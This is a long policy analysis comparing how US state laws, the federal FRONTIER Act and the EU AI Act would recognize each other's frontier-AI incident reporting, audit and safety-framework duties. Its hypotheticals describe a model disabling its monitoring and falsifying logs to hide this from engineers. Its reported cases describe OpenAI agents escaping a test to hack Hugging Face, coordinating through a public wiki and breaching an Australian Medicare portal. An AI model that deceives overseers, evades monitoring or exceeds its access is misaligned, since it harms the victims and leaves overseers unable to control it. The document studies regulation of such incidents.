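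Suppose a federal law meets all three conditions but has no whistleblower rules. A developer follows the federal law in full, then fires an engineer for telling the state Attorney General about a dangerous model. On a broad reading, the developer has met the federal standard and so complies with the whole Illinois Act, including its ban on retaliation. On a narrow reading, it complies only with the Illinois duties that the federal law also covers, so the ban still applies. (The engineer might also have a claim under Illinois's general Whistleblower Act, which SB 315 leaves intact.)

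The reference to the whole Act supports the broad reading. So does the package of three conditions, since it would make sense to demand more from a federal law that replaced more of the state's. But the words "to the extent" fit the narrow reading better, and the registration section allows only the exceptions it contains. The narrow reading also has a more sensible result. None of the three conditions mentions whistleblowers or registration fees, so the broad reading would waive duties that nobody had compared with federal law.

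Even the narrow reading leaves some doubt about frontier AI frameworks. Suppose the federal law requires developers to write a framework and file it confidentially, while Illinois requires them to publish it. The second condition is that the federal law aims to deal with risk in substantially equivalent ways. Publication is a large part of how the Illinois law works, so the agency could reasonably refuse to designate the federal law. But if the agency looked mainly at the law's purpose, it might accept a confidential framework, and the public would lose access to the document.

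The enforcement provisions don't fit together perfectly either. *Big tech, meet big oversight*, an overview by the law firm McDonald Hopkins, points out that the Attorney General might be able to enforce federal requirements that the federal government declines to enforce. However, the Act's penalty clause lists particular failures, which include failure to report an incident "as required by Section 15" but not failure to meet a designated federal rule.

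This could matter if the federal deadline were shorter than the state's. If a designated federal rule allows 48 hours and a developer reports to both the federal agency and Illinois after 60 hours, the developer has violated section 17 by missing the federal deadline but has met the state's 72-hour deadline in section 15. The Attorney General might have trouble finding a penalty to seek. The case would be easier if the developer had told nobody for a month, because it would have lost the benefit of recognition and also violated section 15.

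### A federal audit wider than the state's own

The third condition appears to demand a broader audit than the Illinois law does. To qualify, a federal law must require audits of incident reporting. An auditor under the Illinois law checks compliance with section 10, which covers frameworks, transparency reports and summaries of risk from internal use. The duty to report incidents is in section 15, so the auditor doesn't directly check it.

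There is some overlap. Section 10 requires a framework to describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the developer must follow its framework. If the developer commits in its framework to reporting incidents to the authorities, the auditor should check whether it did so. But a framework could cover other parts of incident response in detail, such as who can shut a model down, and include little about reporting.

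For example, a developer might discover that a model has disabled some of its monitoring and wrongly conclude that the incident is too minor to report. An auditor reviewing incident reporting would read the developer's internal log and ask why the developer hadn't reported the incident, but an auditor checking only section 10 might confirm that staff had followed the framework's procedure and stop there.

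The agency could avoid the mismatch by emphasizing the words "substantially equivalent to" and accepting any federal audit as broad as the state's own. This would be practical, but it would give little effect to the express reference to incident reporting. The legislature may have wanted that broader check because Illinois would no longer receive the reports itself, or it may have drafted the two sections without comparing them. The mismatch is most obvious in 2027, when a federal law would already need an audit requirement to qualify but Illinois's own audits would not have begun.

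### Whether the package is worth having

The obvious reason for a package is to prevent developers and Congress from picking only the easiest duty. Reporting costs little for a developer that rarely has an incident, while an audit costs money every year and can produce embarrassing findings. Illinois might not want Congress to get credit for regulating frontier AI if it enacted only the easy part.

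If recognition covered only incident reporting, the state's audit duty would stay in force, so developers couldn't use a federal incident report to avoid a state audit. The package is necessary only if recognition releases developers from duties that the federal law doesn't cover, and in that case three conditions aren't enough. If recognition replaces only the matching state duty, the package makes the federal law meet conditions unrelated to that duty.

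A better argument is that audits make incident reports more reliable. A developer might miss an incident or hide it, and an auditor with access to unredacted records might find it. A state that gives up its own reports could reasonably want someone to check the federal ones. This would justify requiring audits of incident reporting, but it is a weaker reason to also require a match on risk mitigation.

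The package might also encourage developers to support a fuller federal law, since an incident-only law would leave them reporting to Illinois separately. The incentive is probably weak because that extra report is short. A duplicate audit would cost much more, so developers would have more reason to lobby for a federal law that spared them one.

Recognizing rules as a package also means that a change to one rule can end recognition of the rest. When Japan's EU equivalence for reinsurance lapsed, its equivalence for group solvency continued because the decisions were separate. By contrast, if Illinois designated a federal law and Congress later weakened only its audit requirement, the whole law would stop qualifying, including its incident-reporting rules. Section 17 would then require the agency to issue updated guidance, but it doesn't specify how long developers would have to adjust.

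Illinois would do better to recognize incident reporting separately and require a copy of each report, as New York does. It could still insist on an audit of reporting if it thought developers were likely to hide incidents. Package recognition has some value for a state that wants to replace its whole law with a federal one, but Illinois would then need to compare all of its law with the federal one.

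### SB 3444 and the EU's safety requirements

Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have recognized much more on much easier terms. It would have protected developers from liability for critical harms if they published a safety and security protocol, followed it before release, and published a transparency report. The protocol was much like a frontier AI framework. Critical harms meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, caused in specified ways, such as with a biological weapon. The protection wouldn't have applied if the developer had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

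A developer that already had a substantially similar protocol could also have qualified by agreeing to be bound by the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act, which provides for codes of practice for general-purpose models. It could instead have signed an agreement giving a US federal agency access to its models for research and evaluation. The bill would also have accepted compliance with another state's substantially similar framework. All of the bill's provisions would have stopped applying if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

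SB 3444 was therefore nearly the opposite of section 17. It would have recognized foreign requirements on safety protocols regardless of whether the EU's rules on incidents or audits matched anything in Illinois. It had no incident-reporting duty of its own, so there was no state requirement for a foreign report to satisfy, and no state agency would have received incident reports under the bill.

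The five questions give these answers for the two designs:

| | Section 17 of SB 315 | EU route in SB 3444 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duties recognized | Unclear, at least incident reporting | Safety protocol and transparency report |
| Test | Match on three categories | Similar protocol and agreement to be bound by EU requirements |
| Duties that remain | Those the federal rule doesn't cover, on the narrow reading | None specified |
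| Information the state receives | No guaranteed copy of incident reports | No reports |
| Who punishes a breach | Illinois Attorney General | No state penalty specified |

The EU route depended on the developer agreeing to the EU requirements, but the bill didn't expressly require the developer to follow them. Suppose a developer agreed to the requirements, neglected one of them, and its model then helped someone release a pathogen that killed 150 people. Families suing in Illinois would argue that the developer had lost its protection. The developer could reply that the bill required it only to agree to be bound, and that enforcing the requirements was up to the EU. A court might not accept this, but section 17 largely avoids the question because a developer complies only "to the extent" that it meets the recognized rule.

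SB 3444 differs even more from the treatment of Canadian prospectuses, over which American investors kept their right to sue. The bill would have accepted the EU's safety requirements but removed much of the liability that might have made developers take them seriously. Accepting the requirements was easier to defend than limiting liability. A developer that already follows a demanding European code gains little from writing a second protocol for Illinois, and the state could have let it use the European one without limiting lawsuits.

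SB 315 has neither the EU route nor the liability shield. It creates no new right to sue for violations but leaves existing remedies in place.

### The FRONTIER Act's three categories

The main proposal in Congress has been to replace state duties category by category. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a broad discussion draft in June 2026. The draft would have preempted, for three years, state laws specifically regulating the development of AI models, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). On 23 July, the two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925).

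Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the text its sponsors released, would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three categories: transparency about catastrophic risk, audits and other independent verification, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* says that the clause targets laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois, and that it matches preemption to the functions the federal law would take over.

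For Illinois, the result would probably be as follows:

| Duty under the Illinois law | Effect of the July text |
| --- | --- |
| Publish a framework and transparency reports | Preempted |
| Send summaries of risk from internal use | Preempted |
| Undergo an annual audit | Preempted |
| Report critical safety incidents | Preempted |
| Register before developing or deploying a model | Probably preempted, as part of the audit category |
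| Protect whistleblowers | Probably not preempted |

The word "new" makes this less certain, because a state could argue that a law already in force doesn't impose a new obligation. The sponsors clearly meant to cover existing state laws, but a court would start with the bill's text.

Preemption would also start before some of the federal duties did. The bill gives the Commerce Department up to 180 days to set up a reporting system and gives large developers at least a year to publish frameworks and arrange audits, but preemption under Section 9 has no such delay. An incident soon after enactment might therefore occur when the state duty was gone and no federal office was ready to take the report. This is much less likely with recognition, because a state can wait until a federal rule is working before designating it. Congress could fix the problem by delaying preemption in each category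 until the corresponding federal duty began.

### Federal reports for state attorneys general

The federal incident duty would be stricter than the states' in some ways. A developer would have 72 hours to report to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and 24 hours to warn law enforcement of an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The bill's definition of a critical safety incident covers any theft of a frontier model's weights and any loss of control. Under the state laws, those events count only if they lead to death or injury, unless another part of the definition applies.

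If thieves copied a model's weights and no one was hurt, the developer would have to report the theft under the FRONTIER Act, but probably not under the three state laws. A federal office could then look for the thieves before they used the model, while a state might not learn of the theft until someone had been injured.

State attorneys general could opt in to receive the incident reports and the regular summaries of risk from internal use. They could also sue developers for violating the federal duties, with penalties of up to $1 million for each day a violation continued. A state would have to notify the federal government of its lawsuit. If the US Attorney General brought a case over the same violation, the state's case would have to wait.

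So states would lose their own rules but keep access to information and some power to punish breaches. California could be better informed than under its own recognition clause, which has no copy rule. The FRONTIER Act also lacks the AI Incident Reporting Act's restrictions on using a developer's report against that developer.

The arrangement has two weaknesses. The opt-in depends on regulations that the Under Secretary "may" issue, so a reluctant official could delay it. The bill also sets no deadline for forwarding reports to the states. If reports stopped arriving, a state would have no recognition to withdraw and would have to ask Congress or the courts for help.

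### The change to a federal floor

On 19 November 2026, Trahan released an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal law. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the full text was still unreleased. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

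A floor raises the same problem as the Illinois package, because someone has to decide whether to compare laws category by category or as a whole. California's incident rule is less protective than the July bill's because it allows 15 days to report. New York and Illinois match the bill's 72-hour deadline but define incidents more narrowly. All three rules might therefore be preempted. Illinois's audit duty might survive, because its audit is broader than the bill's annual audit, which checks only whether a developer follows its framework.

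A category-by-category comparison could produce a single federal incident report and let Illinois keep its audits. A court that compared the laws as a whole might instead keep Illinois's weaker incident rule because the state's audits were stronger, or discard the audits because the federal law was stronger overall. The final bill would need to settle who decides whether a state law is more protective, a question raised in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

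Section 17 could still matter if Illinois's audit duty survived. A developer would want one audit to satisfy both laws, but the July bill's annual audit doesn't expressly cover incident reporting. On a strict reading, Illinois couldn't designate the federal law, and the developer would have to pay for a second audit or have one auditor check both sets of requirements.

The sponsors originally aimed to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A federal floor would do less to prevent a patchwork, because any state could adopt a stricter rule. It would probably reduce duplicate incident reports more than duplicate audits, at least until a state chose a deadline shorter than 72 hours or a broader definition of an incident. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade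 group that wants a single national standard, estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. That estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about AI adoption and covers state AI laws in general, so it is poor evidence about the cost of a few frontier safety duties.

### The bill at the end of the Congress

The FRONTIER Act was still in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce in September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the bill could join a larger package for a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). By 18 November, the bill had 11 cosponsors from both parties (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

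At the start of December, however, Trahan was still rewriting the bill. Lau and colleagues report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

Democrats will then control both chambers, which improves the prospects for a federal floor that protects stronger state laws. Crowell & Moring expect the new majorities to press for frontier AI safety legislation, but caution that divided government makes its scope and timing uncertain. President Trump could veto a bill that left too much power with the states, and supporters of a single national standard could oppose it for the same reason.

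## Whether EU and US state incident reports could stand in for each other

The EU and the three US states all require developers of the most capable AI models to report serious incidents, but they differ on which incidents count. California could accept EU reports of a few kinds of incident without losing much information. The EU would lose a lot of information by accepting a state report, because state reports are much shorter. Neither side currently has the legal power to accept the other's reports.

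### What the EU requires

The EU AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the states' threshold. Article 55(1)(c), quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires developers of these models to keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay". The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, and to national authorities where appropriate.

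Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four harms:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many terms in this definition vague or undefined. In September 2025 the European Commission (2025) published draft guidance on serious incidents, but it covers a separate duty for high-risk AI systems and leaves out Article 55. Developers of general-purpose models have to rely on a reporting template and a code of practice.

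The code is voluntary, and developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets deadlines that the Act doesn't. They run from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved:

| Event | Deadline for the initial report |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
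| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

A developer doesn't need proof that its model caused the event. It has to report if it suspects this "with reasonable likelihood".

The code sets a five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches, but they are not among the Act's four harms. Under the code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation. A developer could therefore argue that a breach needs no report unless it also causes one of the four harms. That reading would make the five-day deadline largely redundant, which counts against it, but the argument is more plausible for a developer that never signed the code.

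### The two sets of duties compared

The table combines the Act and the code on the EU side, and the laws of California, New York and Illinois on the other:

| | EU | US states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | One of the four harms or, under the code, a serious cybersecurity breach | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or dangerous deception of the developer |
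| Clock | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois, 24 hours for imminent danger |
| Recipient | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | A state office, and in Illinois also the Attorney General; an appropriate authority, such as the police, for imminent danger |
| Content | Seven items at first and nine by the end | Date, reason the incident qualifies, short description and, in California and New York, whether it involved internal use |
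| Confidentiality | Article 78 of the AI Act | Exemption from public-records laws in California and Illinois |
| Follow-up | Updates at least every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolution | The developer may amend its report |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation in California, up to $3 million for later violations in New York |

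The source for the EU penalty is Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), which notes that the AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026.

EU and US reports differ most in content. An initial EU report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence that the model was involved, the developer's response and its recommendations to the authorities. The final report adds a root cause analysis, including the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed. It also covers related patterns, such as near misses. If the developer doesn't know something yet, it says so and submits the report anyway.

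A developer can notify a US state of an incident in a one-page report and leave most of the investigation for later. In the EU, the developer gives the AI Office enough detail to start investigating, then sends updates until it has dealt with the incident.

### Three events under both sets of rules

Suppose thieves copy a frontier model's weights from its developer's servers, and nobody is hurt. Under the code, the developer has five days to report. The glossary defines exfiltration to include access by any "unauthorised actor", so this covers theft by people as well as by the model itself. The three states would require a report only if the theft led to death or injury.

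Suppose a model falsifies its activity logs during ordinary work at the developer's offices to hide from engineers that it is turning off a safety monitor. The engineers catch the model before it does any harm. All three states require a report if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The EU probably doesn't require one. The code defines deception to include evading oversight, but deception alone is not a serious incident and has no reporting deadline. At most it is a near miss, which developers mention when they report another incident. The AI Office might still learn about it, since developers that discover a new risk may have to reassess the model and tell the office what they have done.

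In a third case, an AI agent attacks a hospital's network in Lyon, ambulances have to go elsewhere, and one patient dies. The code allows ten days for a death and five for a cyberattack. If the attack also irreversibly disrupted the hospital, the developer would have only two days. Reporting by the earliest of these deadlines would satisfy them all.

Whether the states require a report of the death depends on who controlled the agent. If the agent had escaped from its developer, a loss of control caused the death, and all three states require a report. If a criminal had told the agent to attack the hospital, the developer could argue that it never lost control of the model. One death is also far below the states' threshold for a catastrophic risk.

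| Event | EU | US states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stolen weights, no injury | Report within 5 days under the code | No report |
| Deception outside a test, no harm yet | Probably no report | Report if it shows materially higher catastrophic risk |
| One death, with the agent out of control | Report within 5 days, or 2 if infrastructure is irreversibly disrupted | Report |
| One death, with a criminal directing the agent | Same | Probably no report |

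The EU and the US states each require reports of some events that the other does not. The EU covers a wider range of harm, because it includes a single death from any cause involving the model, while the states cover a wider range of warning signs, at least for deception. If either side stopped requiring its own reports altogether, it would miss some of the events its law was meant to catch.

### How OpenAI has applied the EU duty

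Whether EU and US state incident reports could stand in for each other depends largely on what counts as "serious", which developers are the first to decide. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported this to the EU's AI Office. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026), it did not report two other incidents.

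One of these concerned RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers said OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a security flaw there, but OpenAI said it could not confirm this. The other concerned a German wiki for software developers. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reports that researchers traced 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents, which had used the wiki to store results and leave each other messages.

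The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that an agent-filled wiki doesn't fit neatly under the code's categories of security breaches or serious harm. A regulator would want to know that thousands of agents were coordinating on a public website, but it's hard to say who was seriously harmed. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the reporting duty fairly narrowly.

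The attack on Hugging Face has raised doubts about which incidents must be reported under the EU AI Act. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that Euronews found legal experts who disputed whether the Act applied to the summer's incidents. State law is clearer about incidents during a developer's internal use of a model, which it expressly covers. But the attack caused no known injury, so the states would require a report only if the agents had also deceived OpenAI in a sufficiently dangerous way.

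The AI Office can request more information when it thinks it has received too little. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) reports that the office sent its first binding requests on 29 August, some of them about security and monitoring. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself. Euronews reported that it wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic because their voluntary disclosures were insufficient.

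A state that accepted EU reports would inherit these uncertainties. If a developer decided that an incident wasn't serious under EU law, it might report it to nobody. With separate duties, the developer would also have to consider the states' definition, which might require a report. Duplicate reporting takes the developer some time, but it makes a mistaken reading of one law less likely to leave every regulator uninformed.

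### Recognition in one direction, for a few events

Of the US states, California could most easily accept an EU report. No EU deadline is longer than California's 15-day deadline, and the EU report contains nearly everything California requires. The main omission is whether the incident involved internal use, which the developer could add in one line. California would still need its own rule for deception, and it would have to keep its 24-hour duty for imminent danger, since the shortest EU deadline is two days.

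New York and Illinois require incident reports within 72 hours, and only the EU's two-day deadline for infrastructure incidents is fast enough to meet that limit. If the two states accepted EU reports in place of their own, they would have to wait longer than their laws allow for reports of most other events.

The main problem with using a US state report in place of an EU one is that it would usually lack information the EU requires. A New York report would often reach the AI Office before the EU deadline, but it wouldn't have to identify the victims or explain what the developer was doing about the incident. A California report could leave out required information and also arrive too late. The AI Office would have to ask for the missing information in almost every case, so the developer would end up writing the EU report anyway.

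Recognition would save little work even where it made sense. Suppose a developer learns on the morning of Monday 7 June 2027 that its escaped agent caused the death in Lyon. It has to report to New York and Illinois by Thursday morning and to the EU by Saturday, assuming the disruption wasn't irreversible. California's deadline is 22 June. If California accepted the EU report, the developer would avoid filling in one short form with facts it had already sent to New York.

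### What EU law allows

The AI Act has no clause that recognizes incident reports made to foreign governments. The closest clause is Article 73(9), which recognizes other EU laws.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Paragraph 9 narrows this duty for certain high-risk systems, including some used in lending, if another EU law already gives the provider equivalent reporting duties. Under the AI Act, the provider then has to report only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance For Serious AI Incidents* (2025) gives financial services as an example.

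Suppose a bank builds its own AI system to decide who gets a loan. A malfunction shuts the system down, and the bank reports it under the EU's cybersecurity law for financial firms. The bank doesn't have to report the shutdown again under the AI Act if the two laws' reporting duties are equivalent. But if the system had also been rejecting applicants because of their ethnic origin, the bank would have to report the discrimination under the AI Act, since a cybersecurity report might not mention it.

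The AI Act accepts another law's reports on three of the four harms and still requires its own reports on the fourth. This division is sensible, and an EU–US arrangement could copy it by recognizing reports of deaths and keeping separate reports of deception. But unlike the NIS2 rules on cyber incidents, Article 73(9) doesn't make recognition depend on the authorities sharing reports.

Article 73(9) can't help a developer that has reported to California, because it covers only duties under EU law and only high-risk systems, not general-purpose models. It also has little practical effect yet. Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but the EU has since postponed its main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

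Article 39 of the Act allows testing bodies from a country that has an agreement with the EU to check high-risk systems. The Act has no similar clause for incident reports, which makes it difficult to argue that the Commission already has an unstated power to recognize foreign ones.

Without new legislation, the Commission's AI Office could still accept a document that a developer had written for a US state, because Article 55 specifies that reports go to the office but doesn't prescribe a form. The developer would have to send the document to the office and include the seven items. The European Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to let a developer report only to California.

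If a developer no longer had to send its report to the AI Office, the AI Office would also need a way to get the report from California. Article 78 lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have a suitable confidentiality arrangement with the EU. That would help regulators share reports, but it wouldn't relieve developers of any duty to file them.

### What a US state would have to change

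A state legislature would first have to extend its recognition clause from federal rules to foreign ones. For California, deleting the word "federal" would make a foreign rule eligible, but it would leave several problems:

- **The voluntary code.** The AI Act has no deadlines in days for general-purpose models, so California would have to designate the code as well. The present clause includes federal guidance documents, and a broader one could include a foreign code.
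- **Events outside EU law.** A developer would have to go on reporting dangerous deception to the state. The law should state this expressly, because the present wording leaves it unclear what happens when a recognized rule covers fewer events.
- **A copy of the report.** California would need to require one, as New York does for federal reports. It should also make clear that its public-records exemption covers the copy, which would contain far more sensitive detail than a state report.
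- **Questions to the EU.** According to the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack, state officials may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. Foreign governments aren't on the list, so it would be hard for officials to discuss a report with the AI Office.

The text from the Illinois General Assembly lists the same recipients. Illinois would also have to drop its audit condition or find an EU requirement that meets it.

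An EU rule would be harder to enforce than a federal one. Because breaking a recognized rule violates California law, a state court might have to decide whether a cybersecurity breach was "serious" under an EU code, perhaps before any EU court had considered the question. California could avoid this by accepting the EU report but applying its own definition and deadline, so that a developer would break state law only if it failed to report something California itself required.

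A state could make this kind of change alone, but a binding agreement to exchange reports with the EU would raise a problem because the US Constitution requires Congress to consent to agreements between a state and a foreign power.

A much simpler option is to let developers attach an EU report to the state form. California asks for "a short and plain statement describing the critical safety incident", which a developer could take from the EU report in a few minutes. The state would keep its own deadline and receive more information than it asked for. This probably needs no change to the law, and it would save developers nearly as much work as formal recognition would.

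### Who should have told Australia?

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent was working on a research task about medical spending and retrieved some data that wasn't public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents released to the Australian parliament:

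| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal was vulnerable |
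| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and national cybersecurity officials have been told |

OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still criticized the company for taking so long to notify the government.

Relying on a report to another government might not have helped, because OpenAI may not have had to file one. California's law probably didn't require a report, because nobody was hurt and there is no public evidence that the agent deceived OpenAI in a way that raised catastrophic risk. The EU code might have required one, since it covers cyberattacks, but OpenAI could have argued that the breach wasn't serious or that the AI Act didn't apply to an internal agent attacking an Australian website.

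If the EU duty did apply and OpenAI became aware of the breach on 12 August, its report to the AI Office was due by 17 August, 24 days before OpenAI emailed Australia. The report would have named the victim, so the AI Office would have known that someone had broken into an Australian government system. But the EU rules on serious incidents don't require the office to warn foreign victims, and passing on confidential details could depend on an arrangement under Article 78. If the report had gone to California, officials there would have had no express power to forward it to Australia.

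Australia couldn't have asked for the report either, because it didn't know about the breach. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have become known without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

The developer's regulator needs a report that explains why the developer's safeguards failed, while the victim needs a warning so it can find out what the agent accessed and close the security gap. A short message sent at once helps the victim more than a full analysis a month later. A government can let another regulator collect the analysis, but it shouldn't give up its own warning.

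The warning also has to reach someone who can act on it. OpenAI sent its email to an inbox meant for tips from the public, and the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. Kwon told the hearing that staff saw the breach as a technical matter and contacted their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. A reporting law that named an office in Canberra would have removed much of this delay, even with a deadline no stricter than the EU's.

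Kwon also said that OpenAI had wanted to learn more before contacting anyone. The EU code deals with this fairly well by letting developers send an incomplete first report and add to it later. OpenAI has since changed its approach and, KBC reports, alerted New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours.

*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Kwon supports mandatory reporting of breaches in Australia and elsewhere. The Australian government, which is considering such a duty, could require a short, immediate notice of any incident that affects Australia and accept a copy of the developer's EU report as the longer account. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, so a separate detailed report for every affected country could require a lot of writing and add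 little information.

### What a common format would solve

Several organizations have been working on a standard way to describe AI incidents. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, published a common reporting framework in 2025. It has 29 criteria for describing an incident and leaves each country to decide how to respond under its own laws. The European Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems aims to align the EU's incident monitoring with the OECD framework "wherever possible". According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), the guidance also covers overlaps with reporting duties under other EU laws.

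The Commission published a separate template for general-purpose models on 4 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, 2025). It follows the content requirements in the code. The law firm act legal criticizes it for lacking a clear field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. Without such a field, regulators exchanging reports could easily mistake an early guess about the cause for the developer's final conclusion.

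A common format would let a developer write one account of an incident and send it to several regulators. It would also make reports easier to compare. If California and the EU both received reports of the hospital attack, a shared incident number and common terms for types of harm would help them avoid counting it twice. Companies may find a common format convenient because they already deal with the two regimes together. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers both "systemic risk", the EU's term, and "critical safety incident", the states' term.

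The format wouldn't determine which incidents developers must report. A developer would still have to report the theft of its model weights only to the EU, and would probably still have to report being deceived by its model only to the states. The format also wouldn't change the deadlines, authorize California to send reports abroad or determine whether a regulator could use a report to punish the developer.

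There is also less agreement on what the reports are for than the work on formats might suggest. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) finds that existing proposals have different and sometimes conflicting designs and policy goals. A regulator that wants to learn from near misses might promise confidentiality and ask for a lot of detail, while one that mainly wants to punish violations might need evidence it can use in court. Even with the same form, they could get very different answers, because a developer will write more freely for the first regulator.

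## Whether incident reporting can be separated from published safety frameworks

A government can accept incident reports made under another regime's rules and still require developers to publish frontier AI frameworks. The two duties overlap in several places, but most overlaps cause little trouble if the recognizing government keeps its own framework duty and gets a copy of each report. Recognizing frameworks is harder, because the US states require developers to publish them while the EU code mainly requires developers to show them to the AI Office.

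### Why a framework may not need recognition

An incident report covers one event. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires only four pieces of information in a report. A regulator can compare the rule's incident definition, deadline, recipient and required fields with those of another rule.

A framework is a standing document about the developer's whole approach to catastrophic risk. California requires it to cover ten topics, including how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, protects model weights and uses outside assessors. The developer must describe its approach to each topic, but the law mostly lets the developer choose that approach. Two companies could therefore comply with the same law by publishing very different frameworks, and a regulator that compared two framework laws would learn little about what either company does.

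Frameworks also need recognition less than incident reports do. A developer can publish its framework on its website for every regulator to read, but it has to send an incident report to each authority by that authority's deadline. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the frameworks that California and New York require as identical, so one document can satisfy both. One document may also work for both California and the EU. OpenAI cited California's law and the EU code when it released its Frontier Governance Framework, according to CIO Dive, though a regulator could disagree that the document satisfies both.

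A single document can still lead to more than one penalty. Suppose a developer publishes one framework for California and New York, promises in it to have outside experts test every new model, and then releases a model without those tests. California can seek up to $1 million for breaking the framework. New York can seek up to another $1 million, or up to $3 million if the developer has violated its law before. Recognition between the two states could spare the developer one of the penalties, but it would save hardly any writing because one framework already serves both states.

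The developer also has to keep the document current for each regime. If it approves a material change on Monday 7 June 2027, it must show the AI Office the new version by 14 June under the EU code, and publish the new version and its reasons for the change by 7 July under California law. Publishing by 14 June would meet both deadlines, as long as the AI Office also received anything the developer left out of the public version. New York's oversight office can add publication requirements by regulation, so one document might not always be enough there.

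### Where the two duties depend on each other

The main argument against separation is that legislators wrote the two duties to work together. Section 22757.12(a)(8) of California's code, for example, requires a framework to describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. New York has the same requirement.

If California recognized a federal incident rule, this requirement would still make the developer explain how it looks for incidents that meet California's definition, even if the federal definition were narrower. The explanation would be a small burden for the developer, and the state would learn from it whether anyone at the company is looking for the incidents that the federal rule leaves out.

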